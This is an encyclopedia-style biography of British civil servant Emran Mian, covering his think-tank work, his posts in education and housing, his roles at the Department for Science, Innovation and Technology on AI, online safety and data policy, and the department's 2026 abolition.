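# Emran Mian: from the Social Market Foundation to head of the UK's technology department

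## What did Emran Mian do before he joined the technology department?

Emran Mian is a British civil servant who became permanent secretary, the most senior official, at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in July 2025. DSIT was then responsible for UK policy on artificial intelligence. A year later, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that it would be abolished. Mian had joined DSIT in 2023. Before that he worked on university fees, ran a think tank and spent six years in senior government posts covering education, housing and local growth.

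His career in outline:

- Before 2013: director of strategy at the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills; executive director of a governance reform unit at the Cabinet Office
- 2013 to early 2017: director of the Social Market Foundation (SMF), an independent London think tank working on economic and social policy
- February 2017 to September 2019: Department for Education, as director of strategy and social mobility, acting director general for higher and further education, and interim director general for strategy and international
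- September 2019 to September 2021: director general for decentralisation and growth, Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government
- September 2021 to July 2023: director general for regeneration at the same ministry, by then the Department for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities
- July 2023 to July 2025: director general for digital technologies and telecoms, DSIT
- From July 2025: permanent secretary, DSIT, and for part of that time head of the government's digital and data profession

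Most of these dates come from his GOV.UK biography, *Emran Mian*, and an older GOV.UK biography with the same title. Susannah Storey of the culture department had taken over his digital and data role by early August 2026, according to *DCMS perm sec Susannah Storey becomes head of digital and data profession* (Markson, 2026).

### Senior grades and the rule of impartiality

Ministers, who are politicians, decide what a British government department does. Civil servants advise them, carry out their decisions and stay when the government changes. The senior civil service has four main grades: deputy director, director, director general and permanent secretary. A director general runs a large group within a department, usually several directorates, each led by a director, and answers to the permanent secretary.

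The permanent secretary manages the department as an organisation and is the chief official adviser to its secretary of state. The permanent secretary is normally also the accounting officer, who must answer to Parliament for the department's spending. An accounting officer who believes a plan is improper or poor value for money can ask the minister for a written direction to proceed, which transfers responsibility to the minister.

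The Cabinet Secretary appoints permanent secretaries with the prime minister's approval. Mian was appointed after an external competition overseen by the independent Civil Service Commission, according to the government's announcement, *New Permanent Secretary at Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*. Permanent secretaries usually serve a fixed term of five years. The new head of the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which took over part of DSIT's work, received a five-year term in September 2026, according to *Cat Little Appointed as New Permanent Secretary*.

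The Civil Service Code, which has had a statutory basis since 2010, obliges officials to serve the government of the day to the best of their ability, whatever its party or their own beliefs. They may argue with a minister in private, but once the minister has decided, they carry out the decision and do not campaign in public for a different one. The constitutional reason is that voters can remove ministers but not officials. The practical reason is that a new minister could hardly rely on an adviser who had spent the previous year attacking the minister's party.

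Mian's writing at the SMF between 2013 and 2017 is a better guide to what he thinks than his statements as an official, because he was publishing his own opinions under his own name. When he has spoken about a policy as an official, he has presented the government's position, which he may or may not have shared. A director general's list of responsibilities also doesn't show who came up with the policies on it.

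### Early posts and the Browne review

The fullest account of Mian's early career is in the education press. Whittaker, in *DfE hires grammar school critic as head of strategy and social mobility*, lists him as director of strategy at the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills and executive director for the governance reform and partnerships unit at the Cabinet Office. Some official accounts, including the 2023 press release *Emran Mian appointed as Director General, Digital Technologies and Telecoms*, place him instead at the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy. That department was only created in July 2016, when Mian was at the Social Market Foundation, so Whittaker's version is almost certainly right.

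The best-known work of this period is the Browne review, an inquiry into how England should pay for its universities. The Labour government set it up in November 2009 under Lord Browne, a former chief executive of the oil company BP, and it covered fees and financial support for students. Browne and six other panel members published their report, *Securing a sustainable future for higher education*, on 12 October 2010, after a coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats had taken office.

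Universities in England could then charge up to £3,290 a year. The state lent students the money and they repaid it out of later earnings. Browne's panel proposed removing the cap, but a university that charged more than £6,000 would pay the government a levy, which rose with the fee, towards the cost of the larger loans. Graduates would start to repay at an income of £21,000 instead of £15,000, at 9% of income above that threshold, and the state would cancel any remaining debt after 30 years. Part-time students would get fee loans on the same basis as full-time students. The panel also wanted to replace four existing bodies with one Higher Education Council.

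This rested on the view that graduates gain from their degrees and should bear more of the cost, and that universities would teach better if their income depended on attracting students. Opponents argued that large debts would put off young people from poorer families, and that degrees deserve public money because they also benefit the public.

Ministers accepted the repayment terms but rejected unlimited fees. They set a basic limit of £6,000 and an absolute limit of £9,000, and any university that charged more than £6,000 had to meet conditions on access for poorer students. They also dropped the proposed levy and single council. The House of Commons approved the new limits by 323 votes to 302 on 9 December 2010, and they took effect for students who started in autumn 2012.

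Wonkhe's *Emran Mian 2016* (2016), a short profile on a website about higher education policy, calls Mian "a key author" of the Browne review. The profile is light-hearted and admiring, and Mian sat on Wonkhe's editorial group, so Wonkhe was well placed to know what he had done but also had reason to be generous about it. Even on Wonkhe's account, his part was in the writing. Browne and the panel made the recommendations, and the coalition set the £9,000 limit that most people remember.

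Mian also published books in these years. *Send In the Idiots* (2006), a non-fiction book he wrote under the pen name Kamran Nazeer, follows several autistic people who had attended the same school into their adult lives. He also wrote for the magazine *Prospect* as Nazeer. His novel *The Banker's Daughter* (2012) was published under his own name. His academic article "The Curious Case of Exclusionary Reasons" (2002) is about the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that a person can have a reason to disregard other reasons, as a soldier does when given an order.

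### The Social Market Foundation, 2013 to 2017

Mian left government in 2013 to run the Social Market Foundation. He succeeded Ian Mulheirn, who was leaving after five years for the consultancy Oxford Economics. The think tank describes itself as non-partisan and argues for "fair markets, complemented by open public services". Its earlier directors included Danny Finkelstein, later a Conservative peer, and Phil Collins, who wrote speeches for Tony Blair.

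The Social Market Foundation, a think tank, lists three papers under Mian's name from the autumn of 2016 in its profile of him, *Emran Mian*. *A switch in time*, published on 8 September, traced the market for personal current accounts and examined whether competition between banks had improved since 2000. A month earlier, the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition regulator, had finished a long investigation of retail banking and found that only about 3% of personal customers moved to another bank in a year.

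*Family Matters*, published on 10 November, examined how parents affect children's performance at school. It was the fourth research paper for the SMF's cross-party Commission on Inequality in Education. *The Employment Divide*, published a week later, examined whether the line between employment and self-employment could be made simpler. UK employees can claim sick pay and challenge unfair dismissal, and their employers pay National Insurance, a payroll tax, on their wages. Self-employed people doing similar work have neither right, and the firms that hire them don't pay the tax. Three weeks before the paper appeared, an employment tribunal ruled that drivers for the taxi company Uber were workers entitled to the minimum wage, not independent contractors as Uber maintained.

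His argument about grammar schools, state secondary schools that select pupils by an exam at about age eleven, drew more attention. A 1998 law banned new ones, and in the summer of 2016 Theresa May's government was preparing to lift the ban, arguing in part that these schools help clever children from poor homes. In an SMF blog post that August, which Whittaker quotes, Mian wrote that grammar schools did not create "ladders of opportunity" for working-class children and took a disproportionate share of their pupils from better-off families. He added that international evidence linked selective school systems to social segregation.

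The evidence on intake supported him. The Sutton Trust, an education charity, found in 2013 that fewer than 3% of children entering grammar schools were poor enough to qualify for free school meals, compared with nearly 18% of children in the areas where those schools operate. May answered that England already had selection "by house price", because richer parents buy homes near good schools.

Mian accepted that rules forcing grammar schools to admit a share of poorer pupils would stop wealthy parents from gaining an advantage by moving nearby. Such a quota would be "social engineering", he wrote, but so were private tuition, the growth of independent schools and Teach First, a charity that places graduates as teachers in disadvantaged areas. "Societies are engineered," he wrote. "They are not the product of an immaculate conception." He argued that the label was not in itself an objection,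 and that any measure bold enough to change social mobility would be called that.

### The Department for Education, 2017 to 2019

A few months after the blog post, the department in charge of the grammar school policy hired Mian, a critic of the policy, as director of strategy and social mobility. He replaced Tom Shinner, the previous head of strategy, who had moved to the new Brexit department. Before Mian started, Whittaker inferred from the words "social mobility" in his title that he would be heavily involved in the grammar school plans. Mian returned to the civil service in February 2017, and the journalist James Kirkup took over at the SMF on 27 March, according to the Social Market Foundation. Theresa May lost her parliamentary majority in the general election that June, and the government dropped the plan for new grammar schools.

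He rose a grade at the department, where the GOV.UK biography lists two temporary posts at director general level. He was acting director general for higher and further education, then interim director general for strategy and international. The first post put him back in charge of university policy, and Williams (2025), in *Emran Mian named as next DSIT permanent secretary*, called him a familiar face in the sector because of it. University fees were by then back on the political agenda, and a government review led by the financier Philip Augar, which ran from February 2018 to May 2019, recommended cutting the maximum fee to £7,500. The official biographies don't connect Mian with that recommendation or with any other particular policy of the department.

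In 2019, while still at the education department, Mian wrote an article about race in the civil service for *Civil Service World*, a trade magazine for officials. He wrote that he was tired of being the only person in meetings who was not white, and that the civil service had not been "bold about creating a platform for ...". He urged colleagues to give up what he called a "halo mentality", the assumption that public servants are good people and so cannot be racist. Jonathan Slater, then the department's permanent secretary, had raised this question directly with the organisation, and Mian admitted that it had surprised him.

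Civil Service World asked him about the article in a 2026 interview, *Not just a policy department*, and he said he still felt the same way. He said the overall picture had improved, but few permanent secretaries and directors general came from ethnic minorities compared with the civil service as a whole, and he was still sometimes the only non-white person in the room. By then he was the civil service's co-race champion, and he put much of his effort in that role into making promotion more structured and consistent.

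He also said Slater's question had struck him because it was about people's judgements and behaviour, while discussion of diversity in large organisations tends to settle on "pipelines and processes", meaning how many people apply and how the promotion rounds work. At first Mian thought this could not apply to colleagues he respected, but he changed his mind as he heard them describe the assumptions that others made about them. The distinction affects the remedy, because a pipeline problem should ease as recruits from minorities work their way up. Mian told Civil Service World that representation was already stronger at entry and middle levels, that progress beyond them was uneven, and that the problem was not one that "fixes itself".

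The impartiality rule allows statements of this kind. Senior officials are expected to lead on how the civil service recruits and promotes staff, and Mian was criticising his own profession rather than a minister's policy.

### Housing, regeneration and local growth, 2019 to 2023

In September 2019 Mian moved to the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government as director general for decentralisation and growth, an appointment reported in The MJ's *New man at MHCLG*. Decentralisation here means passing powers and money from London to elected mayors and councils. The ministry became the Department for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities in September 2021, when Boris Johnson's government made reducing regional inequality one of its main promises.

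His title changed more than once, and the official accounts differ slightly on when. The current GOV.UK biography lists him as director general for regeneration from September 2021. The older biography lists him at the renamed department under his previous title, decentralisation and growth. The announcement of his 2025 promotion gives another title, director general for stronger places. By 2023 his brief had widened to cover regeneration, housing and planning.

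During these years the ministry ran the £3.6 billion Towns Fund, which paid for regeneration in about a hundred English towns, and later helped to run the £4.8 billion Levelling Up Fund for local infrastructure across the UK. The Towns Fund drew a good deal of criticism, including from the Public Accounts Committee, the group of MPs that examines government spending, which complained in November 2020 that ministers had not been transparent about how they chose the towns. Such schemes fell within the general area that Mian's titles describe, but ministers had picked the towns by early September 2019, about when he arrived. In June 2023 he became a Companion of the Order of the Bath, an honour that goes mainly to senior officials and military officers, for services to regeneration.

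A month later he left for DSIT, then five months old, to take over the digital brief from Susannah Storey (Markson, 2023, *DSIT plucks housing director general for key digital role*).

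## What was he responsible for as director general from 2023 to 2025?

As director general for digital technologies and telecoms, Mian oversaw DSIT's work on online regulation, data and broadband, and much of its work on AI.

### Why the government created DSIT

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, created DSIT on 7 February 2023 by merging the science and innovation side of the business department with the digital side of the culture department. *Making Government Deliver for the British People* (2023), a UK government policy paper on the changes, argued that science and technology had become central to the economy and everyday life, and noted how much the culture department's digital work had grown. Ministers wanted one department to support research and help turn it into companies and products.

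The Institute for Government, a think tank, saw some logic in the old arrangement, which put digital policy in the culture ministry, because most entertainment and news now arrives electronically. But it also described a sense that digital policy was too important to the economy to sit there. It estimated that film and music together added perhaps £8–10 billion to the UK economy, less than the five biggest technology firms' revenue in a week.

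DSIT inherited three unfinished bills, on online safety, data protection and competition in digital markets, and a promise to regulate AI in a "pro-innovation" way. Michelle Donelan was its first secretary of state and Sarah Munby its first permanent secretary. Susannah Storey, one of its two founding directors general, left in the summer of 2023 to become permanent secretary at the culture department, and Mian took over her post.

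### The job as announced, and how it changed

The government set out his duties on 17 July 2023 in *Emran Mian appointed as Director General, Digital Technologies and Telecoms*. He was to manage relations with Ofcom, which regulates broadcasting and telecoms and was about to take on online safety, and with the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. Both regulators decide for themselves which companies to investigate and fine. The department deals with matters such as their legal powers and the appointment of Ofcom's chair.

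He also oversaw Building Digital UK, the agency that runs Project Gigabit. This £5 billion programme pays companies to lay fast broadband where it would otherwise be unprofitable. The government expected gigabit broadband, which can carry 1,000 megabits a second, to reach more than 85% of premises by 2025. It did, mostly because companies built networks in other areas at their own expense. In June 2025 ministers delayed the target for near-universal coverage from 2030 to 2032. Mian supervised the programme but did not run it day to day, because agencies like Building Digital UK have their own chief executives, who answer for their operations and budgets (DSIT, 2024).

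According to the press release, he would also have "a central role" in preparing the international AI summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. He shared that work with Sunak's two representatives, the technology investor Matt Clifford and the official Jonathan Black.

The government described the job again on 30 June 2025, when it announced his promotion in *New Permanent Secretary at Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*. The two descriptions compare as follows:

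| Subject | July 2023 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Preparing the AI summit; investment in supercomputers | Programmes to attract AI research and AI companies |
| Data | Reform of data rights law; relations with the Information Commissioner | Data use and access policy |
| Online safety | Helping Ofcom to introduce the new rules | Online safety |
| Cybersecurity | Not mentioned | Cybersecurity policy |
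| Broadband | Project Gigabit and Building Digital UK | Not mentioned |
| Digital markets | Economic growth through digital markets | Not mentioned |

AI had moved from one item among several to the top of the list. The other differences are harder to interpret because both descriptions come from short announcements, which may leave out work he still did. He kept "telecoms" in his title, for example, and WIG's *Roundtable with Emran Mian* advertised him as the speaker at an event on digital infrastructure on 2 July 2025.

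Cyber security may not have been new to him either. DSIT took over responsibility for it from the Cabinet Office in June 2025, according to DSIT (2026), but the department was already preparing the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers had announced in July 2024. Also in July 2024, the new Labour government moved the Government Digital Service and two related Cabinet Office units into DSIT, but the June 2025 description of his job does not include them.

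According to the government's announcement of his promotion, Mian ran programmes meant to make the UK a leading country in which "to build an AI company", and these covered data and cybersecurity policy among other things. A trade-press report, Government Transformation's *DSIT appoints Emran Mian as new permanent secretary*, wrongly credits him with involvement in "building an AI company focused on data access and cybersecurity policy", but there was no such company.

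### Which AI teams reported to him?

He was almost certainly responsible for AI policy. The June 2025 description of his role includes the programmes on AI research and AI companies, and DSIT sent him to explain its approach to AI regulation to MPs in November 2023. The policy team was then called the Office for AI. In February 2024 DSIT (2024) renamed it the AI Policy Directorate, which worked alongside the AI Safety Institute (AISI). It also renamed the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a unit that worked on the responsible use of data and AI, as the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit.

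Mian's responsibility for AISI, which tests advanced AI models for serious risks, is harder to establish. It began in 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, under the technology investor Ian Hogarth. Ministers said at the time that the taskforce would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* dates his time as chair from 12 June 2023, a month before Mian's appointment. The taskforce became AISI that November, when DSIT set out its purpose in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023).

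AISI was part of DSIT's core department rather than a separate public body, since DSIT's lists of its agencies and other organisations in 2024 and 2025 don't include it. The core department followed the usual civil service chain of command, according to DSIT (2025), so AISI's director would normally have reported to a director general. Mian is the most likely candidate.

His own evidence to MPs is only suggestive. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), he answered questions about AISI's staff, budget and progress, and spoke of what "we" had built. But he also used "we" for the whole department. When an MP asked about the Counter Disinformation Unit, he said it was "in the part of the department that I lead". He did not say this of AISI, although nobody asked him directly.

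An appointment made after his promotion also fits the idea that AISI had been in his group. In August 2025 Ollie Ilott, a founding director of AISI, became interim director general for AI, responsible for AISI and "AI opportunities", according to the UK government's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. But a new post could have taken over teams from more than one place. None of these documents settles whether AISI reported to Mian. The best place to check is the staff charts DSIT has published since November 2023, which record the post each senior official reports to. The earliest charts are incomplete, because staff from the culture department only began to join DSIT's payroll in spring 2024.

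### The Online Safety Act 2023

Parliament had nearly finished passing the Online Safety Bill when Mian arrived. Ministers published a first draft in May 2021, and the bill became law on 26 October 2023. Until then, large platforms had mostly set their own rules on harmful content. The act requires social media companies, search engines and other sites that carry users' posts to assess the risk of illegal material and reduce it. Services that children are likely to use must also protect them from content such as pornography and posts that encourage suicide. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025, and the duties to protect children followed in July.

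The main policy choices came before Mian's time. According to the 2023 press release, his task was to work with Ofcom on introducing the new system. There is little public evidence of how he did it. Other people often spoke for DSIT on the subject. That December, the Public Accounts Committee (2023) heard from Munby and Sarah Connolly, the director for security and online harms. Baroness Jones, the minister for online safety, and another director, Talitha Rowland, gave evidence for the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025).

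Mian confirmed that he was in charge of the Counter Disinformation Unit, which had moved to DSIT from the culture department. The unit searched social media for false information that threatened national security or public safety, and told the platforms when a post seemed to break their terms and conditions. The campaign group Big Brother Watch had accused it of monitoring politicians and journalists who criticised the government's pandemic policies. When asked whether the unit would monitor MPs, Mian said he did not expect it to focus on them, given its narrow remit.

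### The 2024 response on AI regulation

In March 2023, four months before Mian joined, DSIT published the white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It proposed no new AI law or AI regulator. Existing regulators would apply five principles in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way for people to challenge decisions. The medicines regulator would deal with AI in medical devices, for example, and the Information Commissioner with AI's use of personal data.

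The government kept this approach in its response to the consultation, published on 6 February 2024. It offered £10 million to help regulators build their expertise and asked several of them to publish their plans by the end of April. It also accepted that the most capable general-purpose AI systems would eventually need legislation. Donelan wrote in a letter about the response that this should come "once understanding of risk has matured". The response created no legal duties for companies or regulators.

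Mian's public part in this policy is clearer than his part in the others. He defended the approach before the committee while the department was still preparing the response, and told MPs that ministers hoped to publish it before the end of 2023. He said he was describing current government policy and that it was not for an official to rule out a future AI law. His advice to ministers remains private. After winning the July 2024 election, Labour promised legislation on the most powerful AI models, but it had not introduced a bill by the time he left the post a year later.

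### The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024

This act became law on 24 May 2024. It lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) give "strategic market status" to a very large technology company that has substantial and entrenched power in a digital activity such as internet search. The CMA can then set rules for how that company treats customers and competitors, such as a ban on favouring its own products. Under ordinary competition law, the regulator usually had to prove that a company had already broken the law, which could take years. The new powers took effect in January 2025 and let the CMA fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

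The act also lets the CMA fine companies for breaking consumer law without first going to court, and it bans fake reviews.

Digital markets were in Mian's brief from the start, but DSIT did not have sole charge of the policy. The CMA came under the Department for Business and Trade, which was also responsible for consumer law. Mian discussed the bill with film and television companies three weeks before it became law, at a meeting advertised in British Screen Forum's *Exclusive Access Policy Roundtable with Emran Mian* (2024). This shows that he explained the bill to an industry it would affect, but not that he designed it.

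### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

In July 2024, Labour's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, asked Matt Clifford to write a plan for using AI to improve public services and the economy. The government published Clifford's 50 recommendations on 13 January 2025 and agreed to take all of them forward. They included "AI growth zones", where data centres would get faster planning decisions and better access to electricity, and a twentyfold increase in public computing power for AI research by 2030. Clifford also proposed a National Data Library to make public data available to researchers and companies. The plan did not change the law, and its effect depended on later funding and decisions.

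Mian had worked with Clifford on the 2023 summit, and by June 2025 his job included programmes to attract AI companies. He also sat on DSIT's board, where AI and the action plan were a main subject in 2024–25, according to DSIT's *Accountability report* (2025). The report also says the department supported the prime minister in developing the plan, without naming any official. Mian very probably had a part in that work, but Clifford wrote the plan and ministers adopted it.

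Government plans for supercomputers, which Mian was to "lead on" according to the 2023 press release, were less steady. In August 2024 the Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, including an £800 million machine at Edinburgh University, saying the previous government had not set aside the money. The action plan then called for a large expansion, and in June 2025 ministers promised up to £750 million for a new supercomputer at Edinburgh. Mian's advice on either decision is not public.

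### The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025

The data bill that DSIT inherited in 2023 failed to pass before the 2024 election. Labour introduced a new version that October, and it became law on 19 June 2025. The act lets ministers set up schemes through which customers can share their data securely with other companies, as bank customers already can. It creates a register of trusted digital identity services and relaxes some limits on decisions made entirely by computer. It replaces the single Information Commissioner with a commission run by a board.

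The bill became famous for the debate over copyright and AI, which it had not originally covered. In December 2024 the government opened a consultation on the subject. Its preferred option was to let developers train AI models on copyrighted works unless the owner had opted out. AI companies wanted clearer rules and argued that strict ones would drive training abroad. Musicians, writers and film-makers, including Elton John and Paul McCartney, objected that the change would give away their work and leave them to police its use.

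Baroness Kidron, a film director and independent member of the House of Lords, proposed amending the data bill to make AI developers disclose which copyrighted works they had used, because owners cannot enforce their rights if they do not know who has copied them. Ministers replied that they should finish the consultation before changing the law. The Lords voted for versions of her amendment several times, but the House of Commons rejected them each time, and the Lords gave way in June 2025. The final act left copyright law unchanged, but it requires the government to publish, within nine months, a report on the use of copyrighted works in AI development and an assessment of the economic effects of its options.

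Both descriptions of Mian's job include data law, and the 2025 one uses the act's words, "data use and access". In May 2024, before the dispute began, he met the screen industry, one of the industries affected, and discussed the earlier data bill and the effect of AI on film and television. His part in the copyright proposal is much less clear. The Intellectual Property Office, a DSIT agency that neither description places under him, was responsible for copyright policy, and Kyle and his fellow ministers defended the proposal in public.

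## What did he do as head of the department, and what happened when it was abolished?

Mian ran DSIT for about a year and spent much of it merging the department with the Government Digital Service (GDS), the unit that builds shared digital services such as GOV.UK. Burnham then divided DSIT's work among three other departments.

### The appointment and the budgets

Sarah Munby, Mian's predecessor, had been a department head since July 2020. In March 2025 she announced that she would leave the civil service that summer (Dunton, 2025, *DSIT perm sec to quit civil service*). The government named Mian as her successor on 30 June. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that Mian "knows this department inside out". According to *New Permanent Secretary at Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, Sir Chris Wormald, then Cabinet Secretary, said Mian would lead delivery of the "blueprint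 for modern digital government", a January 2025 plan for modernising public services. Liz Kendall replaced Kyle that September.

Williams put the department's research budget at £13.9 billion. A profile in the newspaper Eastern Eye, *Emran Mian*, said he was in charge of an £86 billion research settlement and a £3.25 billion transformation fund, but much of that money was not DSIT's. Civil Service World reported a further £1.2 billion for digital work.

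| Figure | What it covers | Whose money it was |
|---|---|---|
| £13.9 billion | Research and development in 2025–26 | DSIT's, though it passed most of it on to funding bodies |
| £86 billion | Research and development across government over four years from 2026–27 | About two-thirds DSIT's; the rest belonged to other departments, such as defence and health |
| £3.25 billion | Reform of public services across government | The Treasury's, for sharing out among departments |
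| £1.2 billion | "Cross-cutting digital priorities" in the 2025 spending review | DSIT's |

DSIT could only coordinate other departments' research money. In December 2025, according to Eastern Eye, Mian told MPs that he planned to collect clear data on what each department was spending, use it to argue for research across government, and then manage the projects together to avoid duplication.

He also had limited control over DSIT's own research money. Most of it went to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), an agency that spends about £10 billion a year, largely through specialist research councils. One of them, the Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC), pays for particle physics, astronomy and nuclear physics. By 2026 its budget was flat while its energy bills were rising, and it had asked projects to look for savings.

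MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee pressed Mian and Kendall about this on 8 July 2026 (*Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2026). One MP cited a survey of 457 early-career researchers in these fields, in which 74% said they were actively considering leaving the UK. Mian replied that the government was accountable for the budget and priorities it gave UKRI, and that UKRI and its councils were responsible for managing within them. Dame Chi Onwurah, the committee's Labour chair, also asked why the minutes of an STFC meeting had been changed. Mian said their accuracy was a matter for UKRI and offered to write to her to explain. She told him the committee was "very confused as to who is accountable and responsible".

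Mian was describing a long-standing British arrangement in which ministers set the overall budget and scientists choose the projects. It protects research from political interference. It also allowed the department to say it had not cut physics while the STFC prepared to fund less.

### Merging with the Government Digital Service

Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had moved GDS to DSIT in 2024, and the government merged GDS with its two sister units in January 2025. Responsibility for cyber security followed in June 2025 so that GDS could build it into its other work. In *Machinery of Government*, Starmer (2025) said this would make public technology more resilient.

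DSIT finished transferring 1,226 staff in summer 2025, about a year after Starmer's decision, and its headcount grew by more than half. Erin Robinson, a former chief operating officer of GDS, ran the programme, according to an official UK government biography. Over the following year the department also absorbed the UK Space Agency and Building Digital UK, the broadband agency.

In his first summer, Mian and his leadership team asked staff what it was like to work at DSIT, and more than 800 officials replied. He told Civil Service World that they were proud of the department's purpose but wanted more trust in expertise, more room to experiment and a clearer idea of what their work achieved. The department drew three official values from the exercise: "expert together", "inventive" and "impact driven". Mian said the test was whether these changed how people behaved day to day.

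In the same interview, after nearly a year in the job, he admitted, "I can't honestly say it's gone 100% smoothly," but mentioned only "some challenges for colleagues". Christine Bellamy, who was running the digital products side of GDS, said the two halves had at first felt like an operational department and a policy department. GDS staff needed quick decisions because they run live services every day, including GOV.UK and the emergency alerts sent to mobile phones. They had to explain these services to DSIT's policy officials, and the two sides had to agree on how to manage risk and approve projects. She said the transition was over, though a "snagging list" remained.

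Mian argued that the merger had made DSIT "a department that builds things" as well as one that writes policy. Bellamy gave the example of the digital driving licence, due to launch later in 2026. She said GDS could never have delivered it alone because it lacked the policy knowledge.

MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee were much more critical in *Rewiring the state* (2026), published that June. They found that the government was spending £26 billion a year on digital technology without a detailed, measurable plan, and concluded that shifting priorities and delays caused by the 2024 move had "hamstrung" delivery of the blueprint. They thought GDS should have stayed in the Cabinet Office, but that it was unrealistic to send it back so late in the parliament. Starmer decided to move GDS, and the first year of delay came before Mian became permanent secretary, but Mian was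 responsible for the second.

### Should one technical chief run government technology?

When Mian became permanent secretary, the government was planning to hire a chief digital officer. The officer would have led GDS, overseen digital work across government and served as DSIT's second permanent secretary, a rank just below Mian's. The government had dropped the plan by the end of the year.

*Government scraps cross-department chief digital officer role* (Trendall, 2025) describes the post's troubled history. The government announced a similar job in 2019 and twice failed to fill it. Mike Potter, a former digital leader at the tax authority, took the post in 2022 but had cancer for much of his time there and left in September 2024. Joanna Davinson came out of retirement and held it for nine months, until September 2025. Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, then told MPs that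 there would be no successor and that Mian would take the lead. *UK digital ID scheme cash will come from existing funds*, in Computer Weekly, also reported the decision.

Mian became the first permanent secretary to head the government's digital and data profession, the specialist group to which digital staff in every department belong. He ran it with a committee of directors general from DSIT and the large departments that deal directly with the public. He justified this "collective leadership model" by arguing that other departments run many of the biggest digital services, so DSIT could not improve them by itself. He also thought the profession would benefit from someone who could "do a bit more of the translation" and speak for it among the most senior officials. Permanent secretaries already headed the policy and operational delivery professions.

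The argument for a single chief is that someone with long experience of building technology should make the hard technical decisions, and that MPs should know whom to blame when they go wrong. Mian's background is in policy, and he also had a whole department to run. When MPs asked Murray whether Mian had the right skills, Murray answered that keeping digital matters at permanent secretary level was the way to get departments to work together. That does not fully explain the decision, because the chief digital officer would have been a second permanent secretary. In *Rewiring the state*, the committee asked for a government chief digital officer with both expertise and permanent secretary rank.

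Mian brought more technical people into the leadership. DSIT created two director general posts for digital work, held by Bellamy and Emily Middleton, who had worked on digital services in local government. It also hired a chief data officer from the Metropolitan Police. But Bellamy and Middleton were only interim appointments, and in January 2026 Computer Weekly reported that the government was looking for a new chief technology officer while two other senior digital jobs had no permanent holder. The shared model therefore never had a full, settled team. It lasted less than a year under Mian, which is too short to judge it by results.

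On 14 July 2026, Mian (2026) wrote to the Public Accounts Committee about the government's progress in building digital and AI skills. He described a coordinated programme of workforce reform, training and performance management. A week later, his department was facing abolition.

### A separate director general for AI

DSIT also gave AI its own director general. Ollie Ilott had held the post on an interim basis since August 2025, and the department advertised it as a permanent job in February 2026, with a salary of up to £174,000. Dunton (2026), in *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*, reported that the successful candidate would lead 500 staff.

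The job was wider than AI. It also took in quantum computing, semiconductors, robotics, engineering biology and advanced materials, as DSIT's *Director General for Emerging Technology and Artificial Intelligence*, the information pack for candidates, explains. Its duties on AI were to:

- carry out the AI Opportunities Action Plan
- oversee AISI, by then renamed the AI Security Institute
- develop AI regulation
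- lead the department's work on online safety, including deepfakes
- represent the UK in international talks that followed the 2023 AI summit.

Much of this had been Mian's work as director general. The pack also shows that AISI reported to a director general who reported to him in his later role, so it would have been among his responsibilities from July 2025, whether or not it was before then.

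One official would have been responsible for both attracting AI companies and regulating them. Someone in that position can see the whole subject and settle conflicts early. The risk is that they settle them in favour of the more urgent aim, usually growth, before ministers hear about them.

In his introduction to the pack, Mian said the department wanted "deep technical curiosity" and an ability to empower experts, rather than "the most technical person in the room". He had defended his own leadership of the digital profession in much the same way. He was due to sit on the interview panel in the week of 11 May, but there is no public record of an appointment. On 10 August, after the break-up had begun, Ilott was named head of a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

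### Where DSIT's work went

Burnham announced the end of DSIT within days of becoming prime minister, and his government set out the changes in a written statement on 21 July 2026. The main destinations are in the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet published the next day:

| New home | Work it took from DSIT |
|---|---|
| Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), previously the Department for Business and Trade | Science and innovation, including UKRI; emerging technologies; the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in AI start-ups |
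| Cabinet Office, including a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet | AI strategy; use of AI in the public sector; AISI |
| Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), the enlarged culture department | GDS; telecoms; online safety; work on disinformation |

City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’* reports where UKRI and the Sovereign AI Fund moved. DCMS also gained sole oversight of Ofcom, which it had shared with DSIT.

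AI policy was split among three parts of government. According to *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026), the Incubator for AI, which builds AI tools for public servants, went to DCMS as part of GDS, while BIST took on AI adoption in the wider economy. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gained the right to attend Cabinet and divided his time between BIST and the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, but had no post in DCMS.

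### The arguments over the break-up

Ministers said technology was no longer a separate sector, because every industry and public service now depended on it. Baroness Anderson, a Cabinet Office minister, told the House of Lords that the new structure would be "more coherent, agile and effective". Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, argued that putting research beside business and trade would help turn British inventions into products. Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’* reported that several former science ministers, including Greg Clark, welcomed the return of science to the business department.

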